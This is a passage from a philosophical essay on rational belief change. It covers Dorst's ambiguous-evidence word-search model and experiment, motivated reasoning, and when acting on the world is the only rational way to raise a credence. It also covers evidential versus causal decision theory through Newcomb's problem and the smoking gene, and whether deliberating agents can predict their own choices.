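| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected value | | 0.5 | about 0.58 |

Haley's credence falls only a little after a failed search, to about 0.44 on average, but rises to 1 after a successful one. Overall, it goes up on average, which violates Reflection.

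Even so, she should welcome the search. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Haley's initial credence of 0.5 is sure to score 0.25. The expected score is about 0.17 for the standard credences and about 0.08 for Dorst's. This makes her case more troubling for Reflection than Das's red sandalwood wall. The person looking at the wall could foresee that her new credence would lead her to bet badly, whereas Haley would be glad to let her later self choose between any bets whose terms were fixed beforehand.

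### Doubting one's own rationality

Dorst gets this result by dropping the assumption that a rational agent is always sure which credences her evidence supports. He calls evidence ambiguous when it leaves her rationally unsure. For example, Haley may know that her credence is 1/3 and still wonder whether it should be 2/3. Dorst proves that if evidence is never ambiguous, an agent can expect an update to improve her decisions only if the update satisfies Reflection. With ambiguous evidence, an update can improve her decisions even if it violates Reflection.

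The model depends heavily on Haley's self-doubt. After a failed search, the rational credence is 2/3 only if there is a word and 1/3 only if there isn't, so if she could tell which credence was rational, she would know whether there is a word. She has to respond to the hints without being sure she has done so. Dorst compares this to humility, which a person can have without knowing she has it.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity disappears once we say what Haley observes. Whether the string really is word-like can't help her unless she notices something about it. So she should consider in advance how likely each impression is if there is a word and if there isn't.

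For example, suppose that when her search fails, the string feels word-like to her in two thirds of the cases where there is a word and in one third of the cases where there isn't. Her credence should then be 1 if she finds a word, 1/2 if she doesn't but the string feels word-like, and 1/5 if it doesn't feel word-like either. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, so the expected value of her later credence is 0.5. On this reply, people's beliefs often drift predictably because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but the drift is a failure of rationality.

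Dorst replies that this objection assumes Haley can distinguish two situations with certainty if she can distinguish them at all, and he sees no reason to grant that. The dispute resembles the one over Salow's access principle, except that it is about impressions instead of walls.

The forum reply seems stronger to me when the agent has a track record. Haley may be unable to say what she noticed about a string, but she can know what credence she ended up with. After a few hundred searches with the answers revealed, she could check how often there was a word when she felt 60 percent sure there was one, and correct her credence. Those corrected credences would satisfy Reflection. Dorst's theory is more plausible for people who get little feedback, as most people do about politics.

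A commenter under the post gives a betting argument. A trader buys a ticket from Haley for 50 cents that pays $1 on heads. After the search, the trader buys a ticket that pays $1 on tails, at the price Haley's new credence makes fair. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the commenter concludes that the trader is certain to profit. In Dorst's model, the trader loses money if there is no word, because the two tickets then cost about $1.17. On average the trader still makes about 8 cents per search, and Haley can foresee this. The example is consistent with Dorst's proof, which covers only bets whose terms don't depend on her later credence, but it shows that the proof gives her limited protection.

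### The experiment

Dorst also tested whether word searches make real people's beliefs diverge. He recruited 250 English speakers online, excluded 25 who failed attention checks, and gave the others evidence about four coin tosses each. In the group that did word searches, some people saw completable strings when the coin landed heads, as Haley did, and the rest saw them when it landed tails.

A comparison group saw marbles drawn from an urn. For participants on the heads rule, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and no black marbles if it had landed tails. A black marble proved heads, and any other marble was weak evidence for tails. As with a word search, one result was much stronger evidence than the other, but with the urn participants could work out exactly what each result supported. If participants' beliefs diverged only because people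 underreact to weak evidence, the urns should have had the same effect as the word searches.

| Average final confidence in heads | Heads rule | Tails rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn draws | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The word searches drove people's beliefs further apart, as Dorst had predicted. Five of his six main preregistered predictions succeeded. The sixth failed because people on the heads rule did not end up significantly more confident of heads after word searches than after urn draws.

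Dorst also tested his explanation more directly. If people pick up on hints that they can't identify, those who fail to find a word should still be more confident when there is one. Participants who said they had found nothing were on average 42 percent confident when there was a word and 39 percent when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dorst noticed that many people who claimed to have found a word weren't very confident of it, so he then counted a search as successful only if the participant reported 100 percent confidence. The averages for unsuccessful searches became 52 and 45 percent, a statistically significant difference. But he hadn't planned this analysis. It also counts someone who found a word and reported 95 percent confidence as having failed, which by itself would raise the average for cases where there was a word.

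It is also unclear whether the participants responded rationally. When there was no word, their average confidence stayed close to 50 percent, although an unsuccessful search should have lowered it. People who don't learn enough from failing to find a word would show much the same pattern.

### Many small steps

On average, a single search raises Haley's credence that a coin landed heads only from 0.5 to 0.58. Dorst argues that a long series of searches can have a much larger effect. Suppose there are thousands of fair coins, with a word search for each. Haley's credence in heads, averaged across the coins, rises to about 0.58, and since the tosses are independent, she becomes almost certain that more than half of them landed heads. She could have predicted this at the start, when her credence that more than half landed heads was about 0.5.

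Haley wouldn't have agreed to the whole series at the start, because near-certainty would have seemed unjustified to her. Dorst has to relax the requirement that an agent trust her next self to make all her decisions at every stage, because he proves that an agent who met it would also trust her final self. Haley forgets each string after the search but keeps her credence about the coin. Each step has to improve her expected accuracy only about how the searches and tosses turned out. Dorst conjectures that the result would disappear if each step also had to improve her accuracy about which credences are rational.

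He defends this by pointing out that it isn't irrational to forget unimportant things, such as what you ate last Tuesday. But the strings are Haley's evidence about the coins, and once she has forgotten them, she can no longer check whether her credences were reasonable.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to scrutinise unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones. Suppose two people disagree about whether guns make a society safer, and each reads one study supporting each side. Each will tend to spend longer on the study he dislikes, find real flaws in it, and become more convinced of his original view.

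Thomas Kelly has argued that this can be rational. It makes sense to look harder at surprising results, and a person who doesn't realise that he is being selective may reasonably be impressed that he found flaws only in the opposing study. Once he realises it, he should allow for the selection, like Salow's juror, and become less confident of his own view if a hard search turns up no flaw in the opposing study.

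Dorst disagrees about the person who realises what he is doing, because he thinks looking for a flaw is like looking for a word. In one of his examples, a woman has credence 0.25 that guns increase safety and scrutinises a study that supports this claim. Her credence falls to 0.2 if she finds a flaw and to about 0.23 if she misses one, and rises to about 0.27 if the study has no flaw. She can expect one round of scrutiny to lower her credence to about 0.242 on average, a drop of less than one percentage point.

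Small shifts like this can add up. Dorst simulated two groups of agents who started with credence 0.5 in a claim and always scrutinised whichever of two studies they expected to make them more accurate. The group that was better at finding flaws in studies that opposed the claim ended up with an average credence of about 0.60, while the group that was better at finding flaws in studies that supported it ended up at about 0.39.

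But these simulated agents care only about accuracy. A motivated reasoner chooses what to check based on what she would like to be true, and she may also demand more of an unwelcome argument than of an equally good welcome one. Ambiguity does not justify that double standard. However, Dorst thinks practical motives may influence which argument a person examines, since examining either one can improve her expected accuracy.

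Both make beliefs drift predictably, so it can be hard to tell from outside which is happening. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test for such drift in language models. The test compares the belief a model expresses at the start of its output with the one it expresses after extended reasoning, and treats a systematic shift towards the initial leaning as a sign of entrenched belief. If Dorst is right, such a shift isn't always irrational.

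### Exploiting the asymmetry on purpose

Suppose the student knows all this and decides to use it. She looks for flaws in each of her reasons for expecting to fail and leaves her reasons for optimism alone. Kelly would say she can't rationally expect this to make her more confident, because she knows how she chose which reasons to examine. Dorst would say she can rationally expect a single search to raise her confidence a little.

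Even on Dorst's view, she can't count on reaching her target credence of 0.8. If she trusts her later self to make her decisions, then her present credence in passing, given that her later credence will be at least 0.8, must also be at least 0.8. Since her present credence in passing is 0.4, her chance of reaching the target is at most 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, the same limit as if she kept sitting mock exams until she reached 0.8. Ambiguous evidence can raise her average credence without raising this limit.

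To do better, the student would need a long series of searches and would need to forget the details along the way, as Haley does. Dorst himself says that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate without selective scrutiny. An agent can drift into overconfidence through steps that each seem reasonable at the time. But if the student plans the whole series, she is aiming for a credence she already considers too high, much like the official who planted false diary entries for herself to find.

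## When is acting on the world the only rational route?

The student can rely on studying to raise her credence from 0.4 to 0.8, but not on looking for evidence or thinking harder. Reflection applies separately to each action she might take. On average, her later credence will equal her present one if she sits a mock exam and exceed it if she studies.

### The derivation

Let A be something the agent can do and H the claim she would like to be confident of. After doing A she will receive exactly one of several possible bodies of evidence, E₁ to Eₙ. If she does A and learns Eᵢ, conditionalization takes her credence in H to P(H | A and Eᵢ). Supposing that she does A, the expected value of her later credence is therefore

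P(E₁ | A) × P(H | A and E₁) + … + P(Eₙ | A) × P(H | A and Eₙ) = P(H | A)

This is the law of total probability again, with "supposing that she does A" added to every term. If she does A, the expected change in her credence is

P(H | A) − P(H)

The result of a mock exam is evidence about whether a student will pass the real one, but her decision to sit the mock is not. For an inquiry of this kind, P(H | A) equals P(H), where H is the claim and A is the act, so the expected change in her credence in H is zero. Salow's argument against biased inquiry left out acts that are themselves evidence for the claim, which are the acts that matter here. Her credence can foreseeably rise only if P(H | A) is greater than P(H), as it is when the act is studying.

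The derivation assumes, as before, that the agent updates rationally, forgets nothing, and knows what her evidence is and what it supports. Das's red sandalwood wall and Dorst's word searches may be exceptions, because the last assumption does not hold in them.

Until now the student had no plans to study, so her credence in passing was 0.4. Suppose she starts to waver and thinks it even odds that she will study. (Some philosophers deny that she can have a credence about a choice she is still making.) Her credence in passing is now

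0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

If she decides to study, it rises to 0.8, and if she decides not to, it falls to 0.4. The average of the two is 0.6, so Reflection holds, as it did for the two possible results of the mock exam. But unlike the result of the mock exam, whether she studies is up to her.

She can also study and then sit a mock exam as accurate as the earlier one. A good mark will then raise her credence to about 0.91, and a bad mark will lower it to about 0.53. The chance of a good mark is now 0.7, so her expected credence is still 0.8, the value that studying gave her.

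At even odds, she thinks her credence is as likely to fall as to rise, so she doesn't expect it to rise. She can foresee only that it will rise if she studies. Had she been 95 percent sure that she would study, her credence in passing would already have been 0.78, and deciding to study would have added just 0.02. She might underestimate the benefit of studying if she looked only at that increase. The benefit is the difference between 0.8 and 0.4, however sure she already is that she will study, because her credence will fall to 0.4 if she doesn't.

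### Four conditions

Acting on the world is the only rational way for an agent to foreseeably raise her credence in H when four conditions hold: H is not settled independently of what she does, some act available to her would promote H, her current credence in H fits her evidence, and she does not manipulate her own mind.

If the student sat the exam yesterday, whether she passed no longer depends on her. She can compare answers with a friend or wait for the results, but she can't use either to make good news more likely. She could study for a resit, which would make it more likely that she passes eventually, but not that she passed yesterday.

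Sometimes an agent can affect her chances of success but can't improve them. A student who has mastered the whole syllabus can lower her chances by staying up all night before the exam, but nothing she can do will raise them. If her credence in passing is 0.9, she has no rational way to aim for 0.95.

An agent who formed her credence hastily should rethink it before deciding whether to act, because she needs the right numbers to make that decision. Suppose the student arrived at 0.4 without counting her coursework, and her evidence really supports 0.7 if she doesn't study and 0.85 if she does. Rethinking raises her credence from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing the world. It also weakens the case for studying, which would now add 0.15 instead of 0.4.

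She could also raise her credence by manipulating herself, like the official who planted false diary entries and then forgot about them. She could foresee the rise, but from her current perspective, her later credence would be too high.

### Causing and indicating

The derivation shows that the act must be evidence for H, but not that it must help to bring H about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

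An act can do both. The table for the exam assumed that the student's choice tells her nothing about which column she is in. But perhaps the students who study tend to be the ones who would do well anyway. At even odds of studying, her credences might then be as follows:

| | Would pass either way | Would pass only with study | Would fail either way | Credence in passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she studies | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
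| Supposing she doesn't | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Averaged over the two rows, her credences in the columns are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If she studies, her credence in passing becomes 0.85. Studying would achieve 0.8 of this given her present credences in the columns, and the other 0.05 comes from good news about what sort of student she is. If she doesn't study, bad news of the same kind puts her credence at 0.3 instead of 0.4. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* gives a general formula for this split between the evidence an act provides about facts the agent can't influence and what the act would bring about given those facts.

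These two quantities correspond to two ways to suppose something. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates them with Nazi Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. If we instead suppose that Germany did in fact have them, we still know that he didn't use them, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented it. Similarly, the student can ask how likely she would be to pass if she studied (0.8), or how confident of passing she should be on learning that she will study (0.85).

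### The smoking gene

An act can also indicate a good outcome without helping to cause it. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies suggested that smoking was harmless and that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The philosopher Reuben Stern calls a world where they were right "Big Tobacco's Dream".

Suppose you are sure that you live in such a world. You enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer, so you value the possible outcomes like this:

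| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Your credence that you will get cancer is 0.8 supposing that you smoke and 0.2 supposing that you don't. You can therefore become 80 percent confident of staying free of cancer by not smoking. That confidence would be justified, because not smoking is good evidence that you lack the gene. But your choice doesn't affect whether you have the gene, so not smoking doesn't make you any healthier.

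Whether you should smoke depends on which decision theory is right. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It weights each outcome by the agent's credence in it supposing that she does the act, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does in this example:

- smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

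On this view you should give up smoking. Causal decision theory, however, uses the same credence in cancer for both acts, because neither affects whether you get it. If that credence is c, smoking has an expected value of 1 − 10c and not smoking has −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a purer case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the textbook's version, you face a transparent box containing £1,000 and a blue box you can't see into. You may take the blue box alone or take both. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both. She has almost always been right about other people.

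| | Blue box contains £1,000,000 | Blue box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose you are 95 percent confident that she has predicted your choice correctly, and you care only about the money. An evidential decision theorist calculates as follows:

- blue box only: 0.95 × £1,000,000 + 0.05 × £0 = £950,000
- both boxes: 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000

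So she takes only the blue box. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the £1,000,000 is already in the blue box or it isn't. If her credence that it is there is m, taking only the blue box has an expected value of £1,000,000 × m, and taking both has an expected value £1,000 higher.

The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, the evidential calculation favours taking the single box whenever the demon is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. In Gallow's version, the predictors are bots that have analysed your social media accounts and are 51 percent reliable, and the guaranteed prize is $10,000. The evidential calculation still favours leaving the prize behind, with an expected value of $510,000 compared with $500,000 for taking it.

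Newcomb's problem has the same pattern of credences as the exam, but without the causal link. If you start at even odds of taking one box or both, your credence that the million is there is 0.5. Deciding to take one box raises it to 0.95, and deciding to take both lowers it to 0.05. Your decision controls which way your credence moves, but it can't change what is in the box, because the demon settled that last night.

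A less fanciful case with this structure involves two prisoners under separate interrogation. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But suppose you are one of them, and you think so much like your partner that you are 80 percent confident she will do whatever you do. You can expect an average sentence of 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 years if you confess. According to evidential decision theory, you should stay silent, even though your choice has no effect on hers.

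### Managing the news

Causal decision theorists complain that an evidential agent manages the news by choosing what would be pleasant to learn, even where another choice would leave her better off. Suppose the demon threatens to show the agent what is in the blue box unless she pays £100,000. An evidential agent should pay, as Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982. If she sees the contents, her choice will no longer be evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. The demon will probably have foreseen this and left the blue box empty. The agent can expect far more if she pays to stay ignorant and then takes one box.

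In another argument against her, a friend has seen inside the blue box and wants you to get as much money as possible. If the box is empty, the friend will advise you to take both boxes so that you at least get £1,000, and the advice will be the same if it is full. So you know, without asking, what a better-informed friend would advise, and it seems perverse to do the opposite.

Evidential decision theorists reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, so someone who wants only money should take one box. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, saw no practical difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, since "you make the news". Ahmed (2021) likewise argues in *Evidential Decision Theory* that people make better decisions by thinking about what their choices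 reveal instead of what they cause.

Causal decision theorists answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich. People who took one box and won already had £1 million in front of them, and would have had £1,000 more if they had taken both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a causal decision theorist can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box before the problem arises, because the prediction still depends on you then and having the disposition helps to put the money there.

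Some evidential decision theorists try to avoid the conflict with what is called the tickle defence. They say that the gene in the smoking case works by causing a desire to smoke, which you can notice as you would a tickle. Once you know whether you have that desire, lighting a cigarette gives you no further evidence about the gene, so you can smoke on either theory.

Ellery Eells and Jeffrey extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. They argue that the demon must have foreseen your choice through your beliefs and desires, so once you are aware of these, your choice should give you no further evidence about what is in the box. Gallow objects that you may not be aware of your beliefs and desires, may not know how they will lead to a choice, and may choose without thinking at all.

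Skyrms found a different problem, which Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. While you are undecided, your choice is still strong evidence about the box, so you lean towards taking one. As you become surer that you will take one, the evidence weakens and taking both begins to look better. You can get stuck between the two. Huttegger describes other plausible models of deliberation in which this doesn't happen, and concludes that the theories conflict only for agents who expect not to be fully effective. Some philosophers, as Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?*, take the more radical view that a deliberating agent should treat her choice as no evidence about the past. If they are right, an evidential agent should take both boxes too, which would end the conflict.

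Everyday decisions are a poor test of the two theories, because acts usually indicate outcomes only by promoting or preventing them, as Joyce (2009) observes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Horwich (2022), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, also argues that intuitions about familiar choices can't establish which theory is right. The student should reach the same decision on either theory unless her choice is strong evidence about her ability.

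I think the causal side has the stronger argument, mainly because of the well-informed friend. But we can say which acts make a belief true without taking sides. Even someone who takes only the blue box should agree that she hasn't put any money in it. She has rationally and predictably raised her credence that it contains money, and she thinks this kind of good news is worth choosing. An agent who wants to make H true needs an act that causes H or makes it more likely to come about.

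### Wanting it to be true and wanting to believe it

So far the student's aim has been a credence of 0.8, but few students care about the number itself. She may want to pass, or she may want to feel confident that she will. Studying can serve both aims, but the best way to study may depend on which she has. Suppose that working through hard problems would teach her a lot but leave her unsure of herself, while rereading her notes would teach her little but make everything feel familiar. She should do the problems if she wants to pass, but rereading is better if she only wants to feel confident, provided that she doesn't stop to think about why the notes feel familiar. Similarly, the man in Salow's example who worries about his colleagues wants to go on thinking that he is popular even if he isn't.

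A person may also want to believe H if H is true and not otherwise. Piller, in *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, calls this the standard view of what a lover of truth wants, and argues that it is mistaken. This desire differs from the other two. It gives the student a reason to sit the mock exam even if a bad mark is more likely than a good one, but no reason to study. Someone can also have a desire about what to believe without knowing which belief would satisfy it. Salow describes someone who wants to agree with his friends about some question but doesn't know what they think. If he trusts their judgement, he can improve his chances of agreeing with them by looking into the question himself.

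Wanting H to be true makes acting on the world the rational choice. An act that promotes H serves this wish directly, and the agent's higher credence is a by-product. She would have the same reason to act even if she would never find out whether it had worked. For someone who only wants to believe H, promoting H is one method among several. She has to choose it only if she also insists on forming her beliefs rationally and has no available act that indicates H without promoting it. If she doesn't mind how she comes by the belief, hypnosis might suit her better than promoting H.

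This also complicates the smoking case, because causal decision theory allows an agent to care about her own state of mind. Suppose you dread cancer, and the dread lowers your utility by 5 times your credence that you will get it. If you smoke, your credence will be 0.8 and the dread will lower your utility by 4. If you don't, your credence will be 0.2 and the dread will lower it by 1. Not smoking therefore reduces the loss from dread by 3, which outweighs the 1 unit of utility you would have got from the pleasure of smoking. A causal decision theorist should then tell you not to smoke, because not smoking causes you to worry less. Not smoking is irrational by her standards only if you care about the cancer itself rather than the dread.

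### Whether the act is worth doing

Even if acting is the only rational way to raise a credence, it may not be rational to act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns values to a student's possible results, taking into account how much she would enjoy not studying:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

The textbook's student has credence 0.9 that she will pass if she studies and 0.2 that she will pass if she doesn't. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

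With the same values, the student in our example should not. Her credences are 0.8 and 0.4, so the calculation is

- studying: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8
- not studying: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8

Studying would double her chance of passing, but she dislikes it too much, and especially dislikes the thought of studying and then failing. For studying to be worthwhile, she would have to be nearly 98 percent sure that she would pass if she studied. Someone who cared more about the exam, or less about her free evenings, could have the same credences and rationally decide to study.

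Conversely, an act can be well worth doing even if it hardly changes a credence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters vote for it. Each vote reduces social welfare by 1 unit because voting is inconvenient, and passing the measure would increase it by more than 1,000 units. Suppose a voter who cares only about the common good has a credence of just 0.001 that the other 999 will all vote for it. Her vote raises the probability that the measure passes from 0 to 0.001, so its expected benefit is more than 1 unit, which outweighs the inconvenience. She should therefore vote, while still believing that the measure will almost certainly fail. Harsanyi, by contrast, thought that such a voter would vote only if she were reasonably sure that the others would.

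## Can an agent predict its own choice while still making it?

While the student was wavering, she had credence 0.5 that she would study. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object, because they hold that someone deciding what to do should assign no probability to any of her options until she has decided. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

As Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains, the ban extends to anything whose probability depends on the choice. If the student's credence in passing is 0.6 overall, 0.8 supposing that she studies and 0.4 supposing that she doesn't, then her credence in studying must be

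(0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5

So if she can't have a credence in studying, she can't have one in passing either. She keeps only the conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.4, which are the only credences she needs to work out what studying is worth.

### The arguments from freedom and from betting

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who comes into some money. He agrees that there are better uses for it, but says that he will gamble it away and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. The paper finds something wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about something that is his to decide. One might conclude that nobody can treat an act both as a free choice and as something to predict.

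Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that onlookers can regard the friend as free and still estimate how likely he is to gamble. The friend can also estimate what he will choose to eat next Tuesday without denying that he will choose it freely. Hájek sees no reason why the same estimate should become illegitimate once the friend starts deliberating. The friend's mistake is to let a forecast replace his decision, and he could avoid that mistake without giving up the forecast.

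Spohn's main argument is about bets. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain should be willing to pay up to £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. Suppose someone offers the student a ticket that pays if she studies. In the last example, studying was worth −0.8 to her and not studying 0.8, so buying the ticket and studying is worthwhile only if she gains more than 1.6 from the bet. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain 2, so she should buy it and study. If it costs 2 and pays 3, she would gain only 1, so she should refuse it. Both tickets cost two thirds of their prize, so no credence that she will study could explain why she accepts one and refuses the other.

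Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is certain to study once she has bought the ticket. Even without that assumption, the offer makes her more likely to study, so it can't measure how likely she was to study before. He concludes that bets are sometimes a bad way to measure credences, not that the credences don't exist. Hájek gives a simpler example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying.

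Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't interfere with the student's choice. She agrees on a price for the ticket, and someone else decides whether she must buy or sell it. If she has no idea which, the deal gives her no motive to study or to avoid studying. If she also judges deals by their worst expected value across the possibilities, she will accept only a price that matches her credence. He admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the bet is a way to make sense of her credence rather than a practical way to measure it.

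### The argument that choice would become empty

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that the theory of rational choice becomes empty if agents assign credences to their own options, though such agents aren't necessarily incoherent. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B, and can buy a ticket that pays £10 if she does A. She should be willing to pay any price up to £10, since she can make sure the ticket pays. If her credence matches the price she would pay, she must be certain that she will do A. But Levi thinks an act isn't open to an agent who is certain she won't do it. A is then her only option, and a rule to prefer A to B excludes nothing.

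Rabinowicz compares the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Similarly, the agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do A, but unwilling to buy it if she might then do B. Levi answers that buying the ticket and doing A is a single option under her control, so the doubt about whether she will do A does not arise.

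Hájek's objections are stronger. He argues that a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and that even if she is, she may still have to work out which act is rational. He also denies that certainty removes an option, since you can be certain that you won't order a shot of petrol with your dinner and still be able to order it.

Spohn's second argument is that credences in one's own acts are useless. The student compares −0.8 with 0.8, and her credence in studying appears in neither figure. But this doesn't show that she has no such credence, and getting rid of it causes problems. Suppose Hájek's credence this afternoon that he will order red wine tonight is 0.5. If it has to vanish at seven o'clock, when he starts deliberating, then his present credence can't equal the expected value of his later one, as Reflection requires. It would also vanish without his having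 learned anything. Rabinowicz adds that such credences can be useful, because a busy person can use them to decide which options aren't worth much thought. In some choices, such as the flight from Death described below, an agent also needs them to calculate the value of her options.

### Beliefs that bring their own evidence

Even if Levi and Spohn are wrong, a credence about one's own choice is unusual. The student may be sure at noon that she won't study and sure five minutes later that she will, without learning anything about the exam. A change like this would normally be irrational.

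Joyce's explanation is that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, in a passage Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. As the student becomes confident that she is deciding to study, her confidence is evidence that she will, provided that her decisions lead to action, so she needs no earlier evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that this new evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts of that kind and the state of the world. He concludes that, while deciding, a free agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. For example, a student who didn't revise for her last four exams needn't treat that as evidence that she won't revise for this one while she is making up her mind.

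Liu and Price test this explanation with a coin that has "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but that is no reason to ignore evidence about the coin before the toss. So Joyce needs to explain what is special about choosing. Liu and Price find the answer in Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you think about what is worth doing, and you know the answer once you decide.

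They also argue that Levi and Joyce disagree mainly about what the word "prediction" means. Levi uses it for a credence based on evidence the agent already had, while Joyce also includes the belief that comes with deciding. Neither thinks that an agent should settle what to do by looking at her past choices.

This reconciliation is plausible for acts that depend only on a present decision, such as ordering wine, and Joyce restricts his claim to those. Studying for an exam is different because it takes weeks, and the student may be tempted to skip any evening's work. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of credence in the 1920s, noted that a person can ask about her future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?" To answer, she has to think of her later self almost as another person and give a lot of weight to her record of keeping resolutions. If the student keeps only half of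 her resolutions, and a broken one doesn't improve her chance of passing, deciding to study should raise her credence in passing to 0.6, not to 0.8.

### Is an intention a belief?

If a decision brings with it a belief that one will act, perhaps an intention is such a belief. Philosophers who explore this idea usually start from Anscombe, who observed that people know what they are doing intentionally without watching themselves. Someone can write on a blackboard with her eyes shut and still say what she is writing. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. If the chalk leaves no mark, the mistake is in the performance, as it is when the shopper in Anscombe's example, discussed earlier, brings home the wrong item.

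She also distinguished predicting one's own future from expressing an intention. "I'm going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker supports with evidence such as feeling ill, whereas "I'm going for a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker supports with a reason for walking.

David Velleman turned this into a theory of what intentions are. He thinks people have a strong desire to know what they are doing. Once the student expects to go to the library this evening, that desire gives her a motive to go, because otherwise she would find herself doing something she hadn't expected. Her expectation therefore helps cause the trip. According to Velleman, her intention to go is this self-fulfilling expectation.

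One objection is that an intention can't be a belief because intentions have the wrong direction of fit. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, answers a more general version by arguing that a belief can cause the facts that make it correct, as God's belief that there would be light did. The friend with the windfall poses no problem for the theory either. If he would gamble no matter what he expected to do, his prediction doesn't cause the gambling, so Velleman needn't count the prediction as an intention.

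A more serious problem is that people can intend to do what they doubt they will achieve. Donald Davidson's example is a man who presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. A defender of the theory can say that the man intends only to press hard, which he does expect to do, and that the copies are his goal. This reply doesn't work for the student who keeps half of her resolutions, because she can sincerely intend to study this month while believing that her chance of doing so is no better than even.

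Joyce's version can allow for the student's doubts because he treats belief as only one component of an intention, alongside something more like a desire. The simple theory, that an intention is just a belief, works best when a decision leads directly to an action, as when someone raises an arm. An intention to revise for a month looks more like a commitment that the student might not keep.

### Choices that undermine themselves

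Forming an intention can change which act looks best. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a "ratifiable" act, meaning one she would still think best once she had decided on it. In Joyce's causal version, the agent supposes that she has irrevocably chosen an act and checks that no other act would then have a higher expected value.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking only the blue box isn't, because whichever you had decided on, you would expect £1,000 more from taking both. Jeffrey hoped this test would let him recommend taking both boxes without giving up evidential decision theory, though he later had doubts about it.

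Some problems have no ratifiable option. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took one from an old story. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book, which was written weeks ago from a prediction of where she would be and is never wrong. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she will survive only if Death goes to the other city.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Because she trusts the book, p is also her credence that Death will be in Aleppo. By causal decision theory, the expected values are

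- going to Aleppo: 1 − p
- staying in Damascus: p

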